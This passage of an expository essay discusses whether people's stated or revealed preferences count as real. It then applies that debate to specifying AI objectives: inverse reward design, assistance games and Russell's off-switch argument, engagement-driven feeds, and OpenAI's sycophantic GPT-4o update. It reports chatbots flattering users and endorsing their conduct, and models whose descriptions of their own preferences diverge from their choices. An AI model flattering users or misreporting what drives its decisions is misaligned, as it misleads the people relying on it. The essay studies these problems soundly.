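4. Few people buy such help.
5. So most people who say they want to change don't, and their choices show what they prefer.

To test the third and fourth premises, Caplan predicted that few people would sign up for StickK, a company that some Yale academics were about to launch. Its customers would forfeit money if they failed to lose weight or meet some other goal. By 2014 StickK's website claimed credit for about 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, which Caplan called a failure by national standards on Econlib (2014). The number is small, less than one cigarette for every ten smokers in the United States.

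But people who want to change can have good reasons not to sign a contract. A naive person sees no need for one, and someone who knows herself better may expect to fail anyway and lose the money, as some of the gym members did. One of Caplan's readers adds that a contract only enlarges an incentive that has already failed.

People are also more willing to restrict themselves when they don't risk a fine. In an experiment described by the Reason Foundation, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current or former customers of a bank and offered 710 people a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or sum the customer had chosen. They reported in 2006 that only 202 of the 710 (28%) opened one, but these customers gave up access to their own money for no extra interest.

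Caplan's second premise is true, but it shows only that saying one wants to change is weak evidence of wanting to. Many smokers have gone beyond saying the respectable thing and have tried to quit.

### Siding with the conscious mind

Scott Alexander, the blogger who also wrote as Yvain, replied to Caplan in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He says he has tried techniques to stop procrastinating without telling anyone, so he can't have been trying to impress people, though he concedes that he could be lying about this to impress his readers. He thinks people who say they want to change usually believe it.

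If so, Alexander argues, Caplan's theory is equivalent to the ordinary theory of weak will. In both, the drunk's conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind determines what he does. The ordinary theory is that he really wants to stop but his unconscious mind takes over his actions, while Caplan's is that he really wants to drink but his conscious mind misrepresents this. Since the theories differ only in which preference counts as real, watching him more closely wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Alexander is right about a man who believes what he says. But a man who knowingly lies about wanting to stop may have no such conflict, and Caplan could be right about him.

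Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can be rational, can be guided by morality and has experiences. Robin Hanson and other readers objected that he had given almost no argument for this, so Alexander expanded on each reason in the comments:

- He knows there are no ghosts, but something in him still wants to flee a haunted house.
- He judges that all lives matter equally, but he feels more for a photogenic American than for a starving Ethiopian.
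- Only beings with experiences deserve moral consideration, and he thinks his unconscious mind has none.

He also has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he compares his other unconscious urges to the urge to close a door 82 times. He admits that this may bias him.

His critics replied that he was letting the conscious mind judge its own case. Alexander answered that everyone has to rely on their own reasoning, including people who believe in evolution. That is a fair answer to a general doubt about reasoning, but Alexander also accepts that people come to believe flattering things about themselves because this helps them persuade others. If he is right, people are especially likely to be wrong in what they consciously say they want.

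The point about experience also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Even if an unconscious urge has no experiences of its own, a person may still suffer from ignoring it. The nurse who stays on her ward to avoid learning that she is ambitious gives up a job she would have consciously enjoyed.

### A truce between the two sides

In *Prefer Peace*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a person's conflicting sides should compromise, and he doesn't claim that unconscious wants are the real ones. No side is strong enough to win outright, he says, so each can expect to get more from a compromise than from a fight. Suppose a student's plan to work and her urge to browse the internet compete for 20 free hours a week. If they fight, she works for 6 hours, browses for 10 and spends 4 doing neither. If she instead settles on 8 hours of work and 12 of browsing, each side gains 2 hours.

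Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that some sides may be better at fighting than at bargaining, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. A reader replied that if fighting wastes something and neither side overestimates its chances, some deal must leave both better off. The reader is right, but both sides also have to keep the deal. Nothing stops the student from browsing for a thirteenth hour unless she treats one lapse as a sign that the deal will collapse, as Ainslie suggests people do.

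Even a deal that holds may not be a fair measure of what should count. Its terms depend on how strong each want is, so an addict's craving would get a larger share as his addiction got worse. Hanson's argument is better as advice on living with conflicting wants than as an account of which ones should count.

In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson says that people who notice they fall short of their ideals can either try harder or admit that they care less about those ideals than they thought. He favours admitting it, because he thinks most people who try harder only deceive themselves further.

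In 2011, Alexander answered the proposal of a compromise by arguing that it makes no sense to negotiate with something that can't keep a promise. He argued that unconscious urges are more like tornadoes than like people in this respect. He used imaginary buttons to illustrate the difference between an urge and a preference. A dieter may be tempted by a cookie in front of him, but he wouldn't press a button that moved a cookie from a shop to his stomach, and he would press one that removed the temptation. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but not one that removed his ambition.

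A reader pointed out that heroin addicts don't fit this division. An addict will think of inventive ways to get heroin, as if pursuing a goal, but may also be willing to press a button that would end his desire for it. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple. Another reader hated procrastinating but avoided advice on how to stop because he feared it might work. He was refusing a real version of the second button, so by Alexander's test his procrastination looks like a preference. The answer may also depend on when someone offers the button, since the smoker might press it on Sunday but refuse on Monday morning.

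Alexander accepted occasional indulgence, which he compared to the small fires that foresters allow so that fuel for a large one doesn't build up. He and Hanson might therefore both advise the dieter to have dessert on Saturdays, but only Hanson would regard this as a concession to a side of the dieter that has its own interests.

### Wei Dai's model of a divided mind

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai describes an imaginary agent as a test for any proposed method of finding out what people really want. The agent has a hidden part, which Dai calls the master, and a conscious part, the slave. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act, but it can give the conscious part pleasure or pain and change what the conscious part wants. The conscious part controls what the agent says and does. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else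 the hidden part has made it want, and it doesn't know that the hidden part exists.

For example, the hidden part might make the agent obsessed with number theory because brilliant mathematicians gain status. The agent sincerely says that she loves mathematics for its own sake. If politics later becomes a better way to gain status, she suddenly decides that mathematics is a waste of time. Dai thinks the model would also explain why some people seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once they have it.

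Dai considers three rules for deciding what this agent prefers. One treats her as a single agent, in which case the hidden part's goals are her real ones and her love of mathematics is only a means to them. Another counts only the conscious part, and the last looks for a compromise. Suppose she receives three job offers before the hidden part has had time to adjust her interests, and that a year later it has turned her towards politics:

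| Offer | Value to hidden part | Value to conscious part now | Value to conscious part in a year | Total now | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure research post | 1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Chair at a famous university | 6 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Seat in parliament | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 17 |

If the hidden part's goals are her real ones, she prefers the seat in parliament both now and in a year. If only the conscious part counts, she prefers the research post now and the seat in a year. A compromise that adds the two values gives her the university chair now and the seat in a year.

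The first rule gives a stable answer, but she would sincerely reject it today. Dai also doubts that it is right to ignore the only part of her that is conscious. A reader objected that the goals Dai attributes to the hidden part may belong to evolution and not to anything in a person's mind. In that case, the first rule would identify why she has her wants rather than what they are.

Dai objects to the second rule because its answer depends on when someone asks. One reader saw nothing wrong with this, since people often fall in love by chance and don't love their partners any less for it. Another argued that people have to be open to changes in what they want to grow up, since a small boy whose conscious wants were protected from all interference would still want sweets and video games as an adult. But a third reader said that the boy he had been fifteen years earlier would have seen the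 changes in him since then as a disaster close to death.

The compromise is unstable too, because one of the parts it balances keeps changing. It also requires a common scale, which the model does not provide. If one point to the hidden part were worth four to the conscious part, the totals now would be 13, 31 and 33, and the compromise would favour parliament from the start.

A comment on Dai's post, apparently by Hanson, suggests a more stable compromise, in which the conscious part adopts interests closer to the hidden part's goals so that they need less adjustment. The mathematician might come to enjoy the kind of mathematics that wins prizes. The drawback, according to the comment, is that she would find it harder to convince others that she didn't care about prizes.

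Dai's model leaves out weak will, because the agent always does what her conscious part wants. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, extended it to cover people who fail to act on their ideals, such as those who volunteer for a charity and then do none of the work. He argued that conscious ideals must have some influence on what people do, because someone who never acted on her professed ideals would convince nobody. If he is right, this is true even of ideals that people acquired to impress others.

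### What a person would want if she knew better

Many philosophers avoid choosing between parts of the mind by asking what a person would want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. In an example Peter Railton gave in 1986, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. If he knew, he would want clear fluids instead. It is natural to give this second want more authority, because Lonnie wants to feel better and only the clear fluids will achieve that.

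The case is easy because Lonnie is wrong only about the means to something he already wants. Cases are harder when better information or reasoning would change what a person wants for its own sake. Fanciullo warns in *On Sense and Preference* that a perfectly rational version of someone might have quite different interests, so giving the actual person what that version wants could leave her indifferent or even upset her. Railton's theory partly avoids this by asking what the informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. For example, a woman who knew every street in Rome would not need a map, but she would want her actual self, who doesn't know the streets, to carry one.

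Fanciullo's other objection is that even a perfectly rational person may want things that are bad for her. For example, a mother might prefer to suffer an illness in place of her child. She isn't making a mistake, but getting what she wants won't make her better off. So knowing what a person would want after full reflection doesn't settle what would be good for her.

Fanciullo distinguishes two senses of "preference". Jill would love some wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Her *behavioural preference*, which takes account of everything that moves her, is for water. Her *genuine preference*, which takes account only of what attracts or repels her, is for wine. Fanciullo argues that choice is closely connected only with behavioural preference, and welfare only with genuine preference. Jill's choice would then show that she prefers water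 on the whole, but not that water is better for her. An addict who no longer gets any pleasure from a drug may have only a behavioural preference for it. People also need not endorse their genuine preferences. The ambitious nurse may have a genuine preference for the manager's job even though she disapproves of that preference.

### Latent preferences

Economists use a similar idea when they advise governments. A *latent preference* is one that a person would act on if she made no errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) explains how the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein rely on such preferences to justify "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any. They say that nudges should make people better off as judged by those people themselves.

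In one of Thaler's stories, guests at a dinner party are spoiling their appetites with a bowl of cashews. He hides the bowl in the kitchen, and everyone is happy. Removing food the guests were choosing to eat could not have helped them if their choices revealed what they preferred, but it could have if they had a latent preference for arriving at dinner hungry.

This works only if someone can tell which choices reveal latent preferences. Hunt Allcott and Sunstein proposed relying on choices that are well informed, considered and active, and giving long-run choices priority when people favour the present. Špecián objects that the first two standards are vague, since people can be more or less informed. Learning can change tastes as well as correct mistakes. A wine expert ranks wines differently from a beginner partly because they taste different to her, so her choices don't show what the beginner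 would enjoy.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a deeper criticism in 2016. They argued that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that no psychological theory supports this picture. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. If people have latent preferences, she must really prefer one of them. But even with all the relevant facts, a perfect memory and complete self-control, she might still find whichever food she saw first more appealing, without making any error in reasoning. Removing her mistakes therefore need not leave her with one consistent preference.

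The criticism is convincing for people who have not yet formed a preference, like the students whose social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for a keyboard. It is less convincing for Lonnie, whose craving depends on a false belief about milk. We can correct a particular mistake without assuming that correcting all of a person's mistakes would make them perfectly consistent.

### Ranking options without an inner agent

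Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to judge a person's welfare from her choices without assuming that she has any consistent preferences behind them. They keep a ranking only if all her choices respect it, whatever the timing, the wording or the order of the options:

> *x* is better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*.

This ranking can't be circular, even if the hiring manager's choices between pairs are. If each of the four candidates ranked above the next, and the last ranked above the first, she could not appoint anyone when all four applied, because she never appoints a candidate when someone ranked above them is available.

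The rule's drawback is that it often gives no answer. Take the hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1, who can have 10 points on one day or another reward a day later. If the later reward is more than 20 points, she waits even when the 10 points are available immediately, so waiting is better for her. If it is 10 points or less, she never waits. Between 10 and 20, she plans to wait but takes the 10 points when the time comes. Her wants conflict only in this range, and there the rule ranks neither option above the other.

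Bernheim and Rangel can get more answers by excluding choices that a person made because of a misunderstanding. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Nobody would infer from this that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car. Excluding their choice is reasonable because there is independent evidence that they misjudged where the traffic was coming from. There is no comparable evidence that the smoker is wrong about what a cigarette is like on Monday morning, so anyone who excludes that choice needs another argument.

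### Whether long-term wants should come first

The usual argument is that the smoker's long-term want should win. In its simplest form it has three premises:

1. On Sunday and on Monday she is ranking the same options.
2. Her ranking changes only because the cigarette is now close.
3. Being close doesn't make a cigarette any better or less harmful.

If all three are true, her Monday ranking depends on something irrelevant, and her Sunday ranking is the better guide. She also holds her long-term view for more of her life. Given a choice between 10 points and 15 points a day later, the discounter with *k* = 1 prefers to wait for the 15 points whenever the 10 points are more than a day away, and changes her mind only during the last day.

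The second premise is the most doubtful. On Monday the smoker may feel withdrawal symptoms that she could barely imagine on Sunday, so she may have learned something. If Gabaix and Laibson are right that people imagine distant events poorly, the plan made long in advance may be the mistake. The number of days on which she holds a view also doesn't show whether it is right, because she could hold a mistaken view for most of her life.

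Špecián adds that what people call their long-run preferences may reflect what is respectable more than what they want. This returns to Caplan's worry, which applies especially to surveys about saving, dieting and smoking, where respondents know the approved answer.

Long-term plans can also be too strict. A workaholic may sincerely plan every January to take a holiday once the next project is finished, and never take one. If long-term wants always came first, leaving work early one evening to see her friends would count as a lapse. Some people even commit themselves in advance to indulgence, for instance by setting aside money that they may spend only on entertainment, and it would be odd to describe them as guarding against impatience.

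One could ask the person afterwards. The smoker might regret Monday's cigarette on Tuesday, while the workaholic is glad that she went out. If someone's views before and after a choice agree, and only her view at the time differs, that is a better reason to overrule that view than the fact that it was short-term. But hindsight isn't neutral either, because by Tuesday the pleasure of the cigarette is over and the harm is still to come. The smoker may then give the pleasure too little weight, just as she may have given it too much on Monday.

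## Giving an AI system an objective when people misjudge their own wants

The smoker's friends can leave open whether her Sunday view or her Monday view should count, but a developer who builds a shopping assistant for her has to give it an objective to act on. If the smoker writes the objective herself, she is stating a preference, and she can be wrong for the same reasons as when she answers a survey. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this as one of the earliest explanations of the problem. People would have to know what they really desire to follow Wiener's advice.

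### How an objective can misreport a want

Someone who writes an objective may leave something out. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, so the robot uses those. The user wanted good tea but forgot to say so, or never considered that the robot might use bad leaves. Asking her whether tea is all she wants would not help much, because she takes too many conditions for granted, such as that the robot should make the tea with water.

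She may also have a false belief. Suppose the user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves, not knowing that the robot can't climb. If the robot knows she believes it can, it can work out that she expected to end up with the good leaves and look for another way to get them. Her mistake is about the robot, but people can also be mistaken about themselves. The ambitious nurse would sincerely tell a job-search program to look only for posts on the wards.

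Finally, she may conceal what she wants. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Suppose a woman likes sushi best and pizza second, while her flatmate hates sushi and loves curry. She might order pizza for herself all week so that the robot treats it as her favourite and chooses it for them both. She would have to go without sushi that week, and Fickinger and colleagues explore how far such sacrifices discourage people from misleading the robot.

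An objective also differs from an ordinary report of what someone wants. When the smoker tells an interviewer that she wants to quit, he can doubt her, and nothing happens if he believes her. An agent that takes its objective literally will act on it, even in situations its designer never thought about. Most designers are reporting other people's wants as well as their own. A company that tells its program to please customers may mainly want their money. Because an objective is both a description and an instruction, it can misdescribe the designer's wants, and even if it describes them correctly, the agent may not adopt it.

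### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground with only dirt and grass, and her reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that followed it literally would drive through lava if that were the shortest way.

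The proposed method assumes that a designer tends to write reward functions that work well in her own tests:

> probability that she writes a reward function ∝ *e*^(*β* × true value of the behaviour it produces in her tests)

Here *β* sets how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from the reward function she wrote. Her tests included no lava, so she would have seen the same behaviour whether her reward function penalised lava, ignored it or rewarded it. The robot should therefore conclude that it doesn't know how she feels about lava.

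The robot must also plan cautiously. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot can cross a patch of lava in four steps or go around it in seven. The robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth 5, 0 or −10 points to Alice.

| How the robot plans | Value of crossing | Value of going round | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the reward function literally | −4 | −7 | Crosses |
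| It averages over what Alice might want | −5.7 | −7 | Crosses |
| It assumes the worst case | −14 | −7 | Goes round |

In simulations, robots that planned for the worst case avoided lava much more often than robots that took the reward function literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognise lava. The drawback is that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

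A hidden want causes a different kind of error. Suppose the nurse tries out two objectives for her job-search program, one that finds ward posts and one that finds management posts. A management post is worth 3 points more to her than a ward post if she is ambitious, and 3 points less if she is devoted to her patients. The program initially assigns equal probability to each possibility, and *β* is 1. An ambitious nurse would then choose the ward objective only 5% of the time by the formula, and a devoted one 95% of the time. If the nurse chooses the ward objective, the program raises its probability that she is devoted to 95%.

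The program is wrong because the formula assumes that the nurse judges the test results by what she really wants, when she actually judges them by what she thinks she wants. Caution could protect the robot in Alice's case because her omission left it uncertain. The nurse's mistake leaves the program confident, and planning for the worst case would still keep her on the ward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and that later models should allow for systematic biases.

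In one follow-up, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues' *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the program repeatedly asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons it expects to be most informative. This worked substantially better than the original method in tests. It would help Alice, who knows she doesn't want her robot in lava once someone mentions it. But the nurse would answer a question about management posts based on the same false belief that led her to choose the ward objective.

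### Games in which only the person knows the goal

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) had already described a more general approach, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act together, and both receive the person's reward. Because only the person knows what that reward is, she has a reason to teach the robot about it and the robot has a reason to learn.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to her and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. But the robot could infer from this only that *θ* was above 0.5. If it had started by treating all values of *θ* as equally likely, it would estimate *θ*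 at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which would be worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own two items are worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

The formal definition of the game assumes that the person observes *θ*, which is false if she has a want she doesn't know about. Suppose she thinks *θ* is 0.9 when it is really 0.1. She will make two paperclips, and the robot will then make 90 more, which will be worth 9 points to her, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. A researcher could change the game so that she sees *θ* imperfectly, but the robot would then need a model of how people misjudge themselves. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it couldn't get such a model from her behaviour alone.

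The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on both papers, built a general proposal on this approach. According to a 2020 summary in Quanta Magazine, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell argues that this uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

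In his example, a robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 points to her, with an average of 10. If every value in that range is equally likely and Harriet knows what she wants, Robbie should ask her first, which raises the average to 18 points because she will turn down the room if she would dislike it.

Now suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the room is worth to her:

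> average value of asking = 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*

Asking is better than booking straight away only if *e* is below about 31%. People probably make mistakes less often than that about hotel rooms, but perhaps not about careers or children. The worse Harriet knows her own wants, the less reason Robbie has to let her decide. A developer who finds this worrying could make Robbie obey the off switch whatever it infers about her.

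Russell acknowledges two difficulties: people behave too irrationally for a machine to infer their preferences easily, and their preferences change. He suggests that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", their views on which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. That might help with manipulative advertising, but people can also be wrong about their meta-preferences.

Recent research has mostly made these games easier to solve. Earlier experiments used about ten goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant in a building game like Minecraft with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63% of the best achievable result, and no efficient method can guarantee more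 unless a widely held belief about computation is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning a full game while the robot is working is still too slow, and solves the special case where the robot can learn all it needs in one step. Faster computation will help a robot learn from someone who knows her own goal, but it can't supply that knowledge if she lacks it.

### Learning from what users do

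Social media companies use programs that predict what each user will click on, share or watch, and show her more of it. They rarely ask users to state an objective. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

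Their model leaves out the profit motive, to show that even a company that only wanted happy users could go wrong. Each user has a forward-looking side, which decides whether to visit the site, and an impulsive side, which sometimes moves on to the next item before the first side can object. The model counts only what the forward-looking side wants:

> average value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
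> average number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *v* is what an item is worth to her while she is still interested, *W* is what she could gain by doing something else, and *q* is the chance that she stays interested after each item. *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side. The first part of each formula covers the time until she has had enough, and the second covers the time she then spends unable to stop.

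Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.6. The company can see the number of items but not what the visit is worth to her.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | She stops visiting | 0 |

The company would see her visits grow from five items to eight with either change, but one makes her better off and the other wipes out everything she gained from visiting. If the company kept making the content more moreish, she would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest visits is worth nothing to the user. Content that is hard to put down can also be more enjoyable, so they don't conclude that all moreish content is bad.

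The user in this model knows herself well enough to quit when her visits stop being worthwhile. A user who underestimated her present bias, as the gym members did, might keep visiting after her visits had become harmful, so the company wouldn't even get the warning of her quitting. The model also assumes that the forward-looking side is right, which is doubtful for a workaholic who regards ten minutes of videos as a lapse.

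### Comparing engagement with what users say

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program of this kind gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's program had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

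The selected tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and made users feel worse about that side (0.17). Users still wanted to see the selected tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06). They preferred the recent ones only when the tweets were political (0.18). The experiment is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want, but not that the program generally shows people tweets they don't want.

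Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by how much each user said she wanted them, to see what would happen if the program followed users' answers. The new selection was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who were only trying to sound respectable, as a sceptic like Caplan could say these users were, would probably have rejected that hostility too. The result also shows that following stated preferences has drawbacks, although each user's selection came from only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's program.

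More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about broader values such as tradition and caring for others. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to express the values they held (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from among these leaned slightly the other way (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) but small for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

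Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting shows people more posts they argue with, but they haven't tested this directly, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people. If they are right, X could match users' values better, without asking them anything, by giving more weight to likes and reposts and less to replies.

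### Chatbots that flatter

Chatbot developers learn from ratings, which are stated preferences about particular answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such behaviour *sycophancy*.

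According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings reward from that of the other changes.

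Experiments suggest that people tend to approve of chatbots that flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more certain that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and find that chatbots endorse users' actions 49% more often than other people do.

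People also choose flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

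However, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found practically no correlation (−0.01) between how sycophantic people thought a chatbot was and whether they intended to use it. They were keener on chatbots that seemed excited (about 0.3) and less keen on ones that grovelled (about −0.2). Cheng and colleagues varied how much the chatbot actually endorsed people's actions, whereas this correlation is based on how sycophantic people judged it to be. The two findings could both be true if people like agreement as long as they don't recognise it as flattery.

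Someone can prefer a flattering answer without having a hidden want for flattery. If she thinks she was right about a quarrel with her sister, she will naturally think that a chatbot which agrees with her gives better advice. Her mistake is about the quarrel, not about what she wants from a chatbot. A researcher could test this by telling her that the chatbot she prefers endorses whatever users say, then letting her choose again. If she wants good advice, she should switch to the other chatbot. If she keeps going back to the first while insisting that she only wants honest advice, she probably wants reassurance more than she admits.

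### What developers say they aim for

Developers now say that they look beyond what users want at the moment. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer them more control, such as a choice of personalities. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the models to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on the models that users would endorse on reflection.

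These aims put endorsed preferences ahead of momentary ones, so developers have to find out what users would endorse. Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. If OpenAI measured it by how many users came back, it might reward flattery again, because flattered users were more willing to return in a study by Cheng and colleagues. It could ask users a month later whether the advice had helped, but someone who never apologised to her sister because a chatbot took her side may still think the chatbot was right.

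OpenAI's rule against sycophancy also didn't stop the update, because nobody had turned it into a test that could block a release. The company has since added such tests and says it will let testers' doubts block a release even when users' ratings are good. This means a few trained testers can sometimes overrule what users say they like, which seems justified when users can't see that the chatbot is telling everyone the same thing.

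### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should not make satisfying preferences the goal at all. They say that preferences leave out much of what people mean by values such as kindness or fairness, that a single scale of better and worse ignores values people can't compare, and that being rational doesn't require maximising anything. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

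This proposal has a clear advantage in dealing with flattery. A good adviser tells a client when he has behaved badly, even if he would rate her more highly for taking his side. A developer who adopted this standard would not have to find out whether the client really wants honesty. The standard could also apply to people whose preferences are still unformed, since an adviser can lay out the options fairly for someone who has not yet ranked them.

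A defender of preferences can reply that most roles require the assistant to know what someone wants. An adviser can't help with a quarrel without knowing whether her client hopes to save the friendship or end it, and he may be wrong about that. The people negotiating standards for each role would also have to say which standards they want, so their mistakes about themselves could affect the result. They may make fewer such mistakes than a user rating an answer about her own quarrel, because they are considering how advisers should treat people in general and have less of their self-image at stake. Role standards could therefore settle how an assistant should handle a doubtful preference, but the assistant would still need to find out what the preference is.

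### Whether a model reports its own preferences correctly

A developer can also ask a language model what it prefers and compare its answer with its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for several models in four areas of medical diagnosis. They asked each model how likely it thought each possibility was and what it would decide, then worked out how bad each outcome would have to be for those decisions to make sense.

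Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it estimates the chance of disease at above 20%. It is choosing as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. If it rates the two mistakes as equally bad when asked, its report doesn't match its choices.

Many of the models were fairly consistent in their decisions but had significant weaknesses in describing the preferences behind them. This mismatch doesn't show that a model is hiding a want or deceiving itself, which would require evidence of a motive. The probabilities a model states may also differ from the ones that shape its decisions, in which case the researchers would infer the wrong costs.

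The models also had trouble adopting preferences that users gave them. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that if people could work out the correct reward function, they could program it into an artificial agent. But a doctor who knew exactly how much worse it was to miss a case than to treat a healthy patient could tell one of these models and still get decisions that weighed the two mistakes differently.
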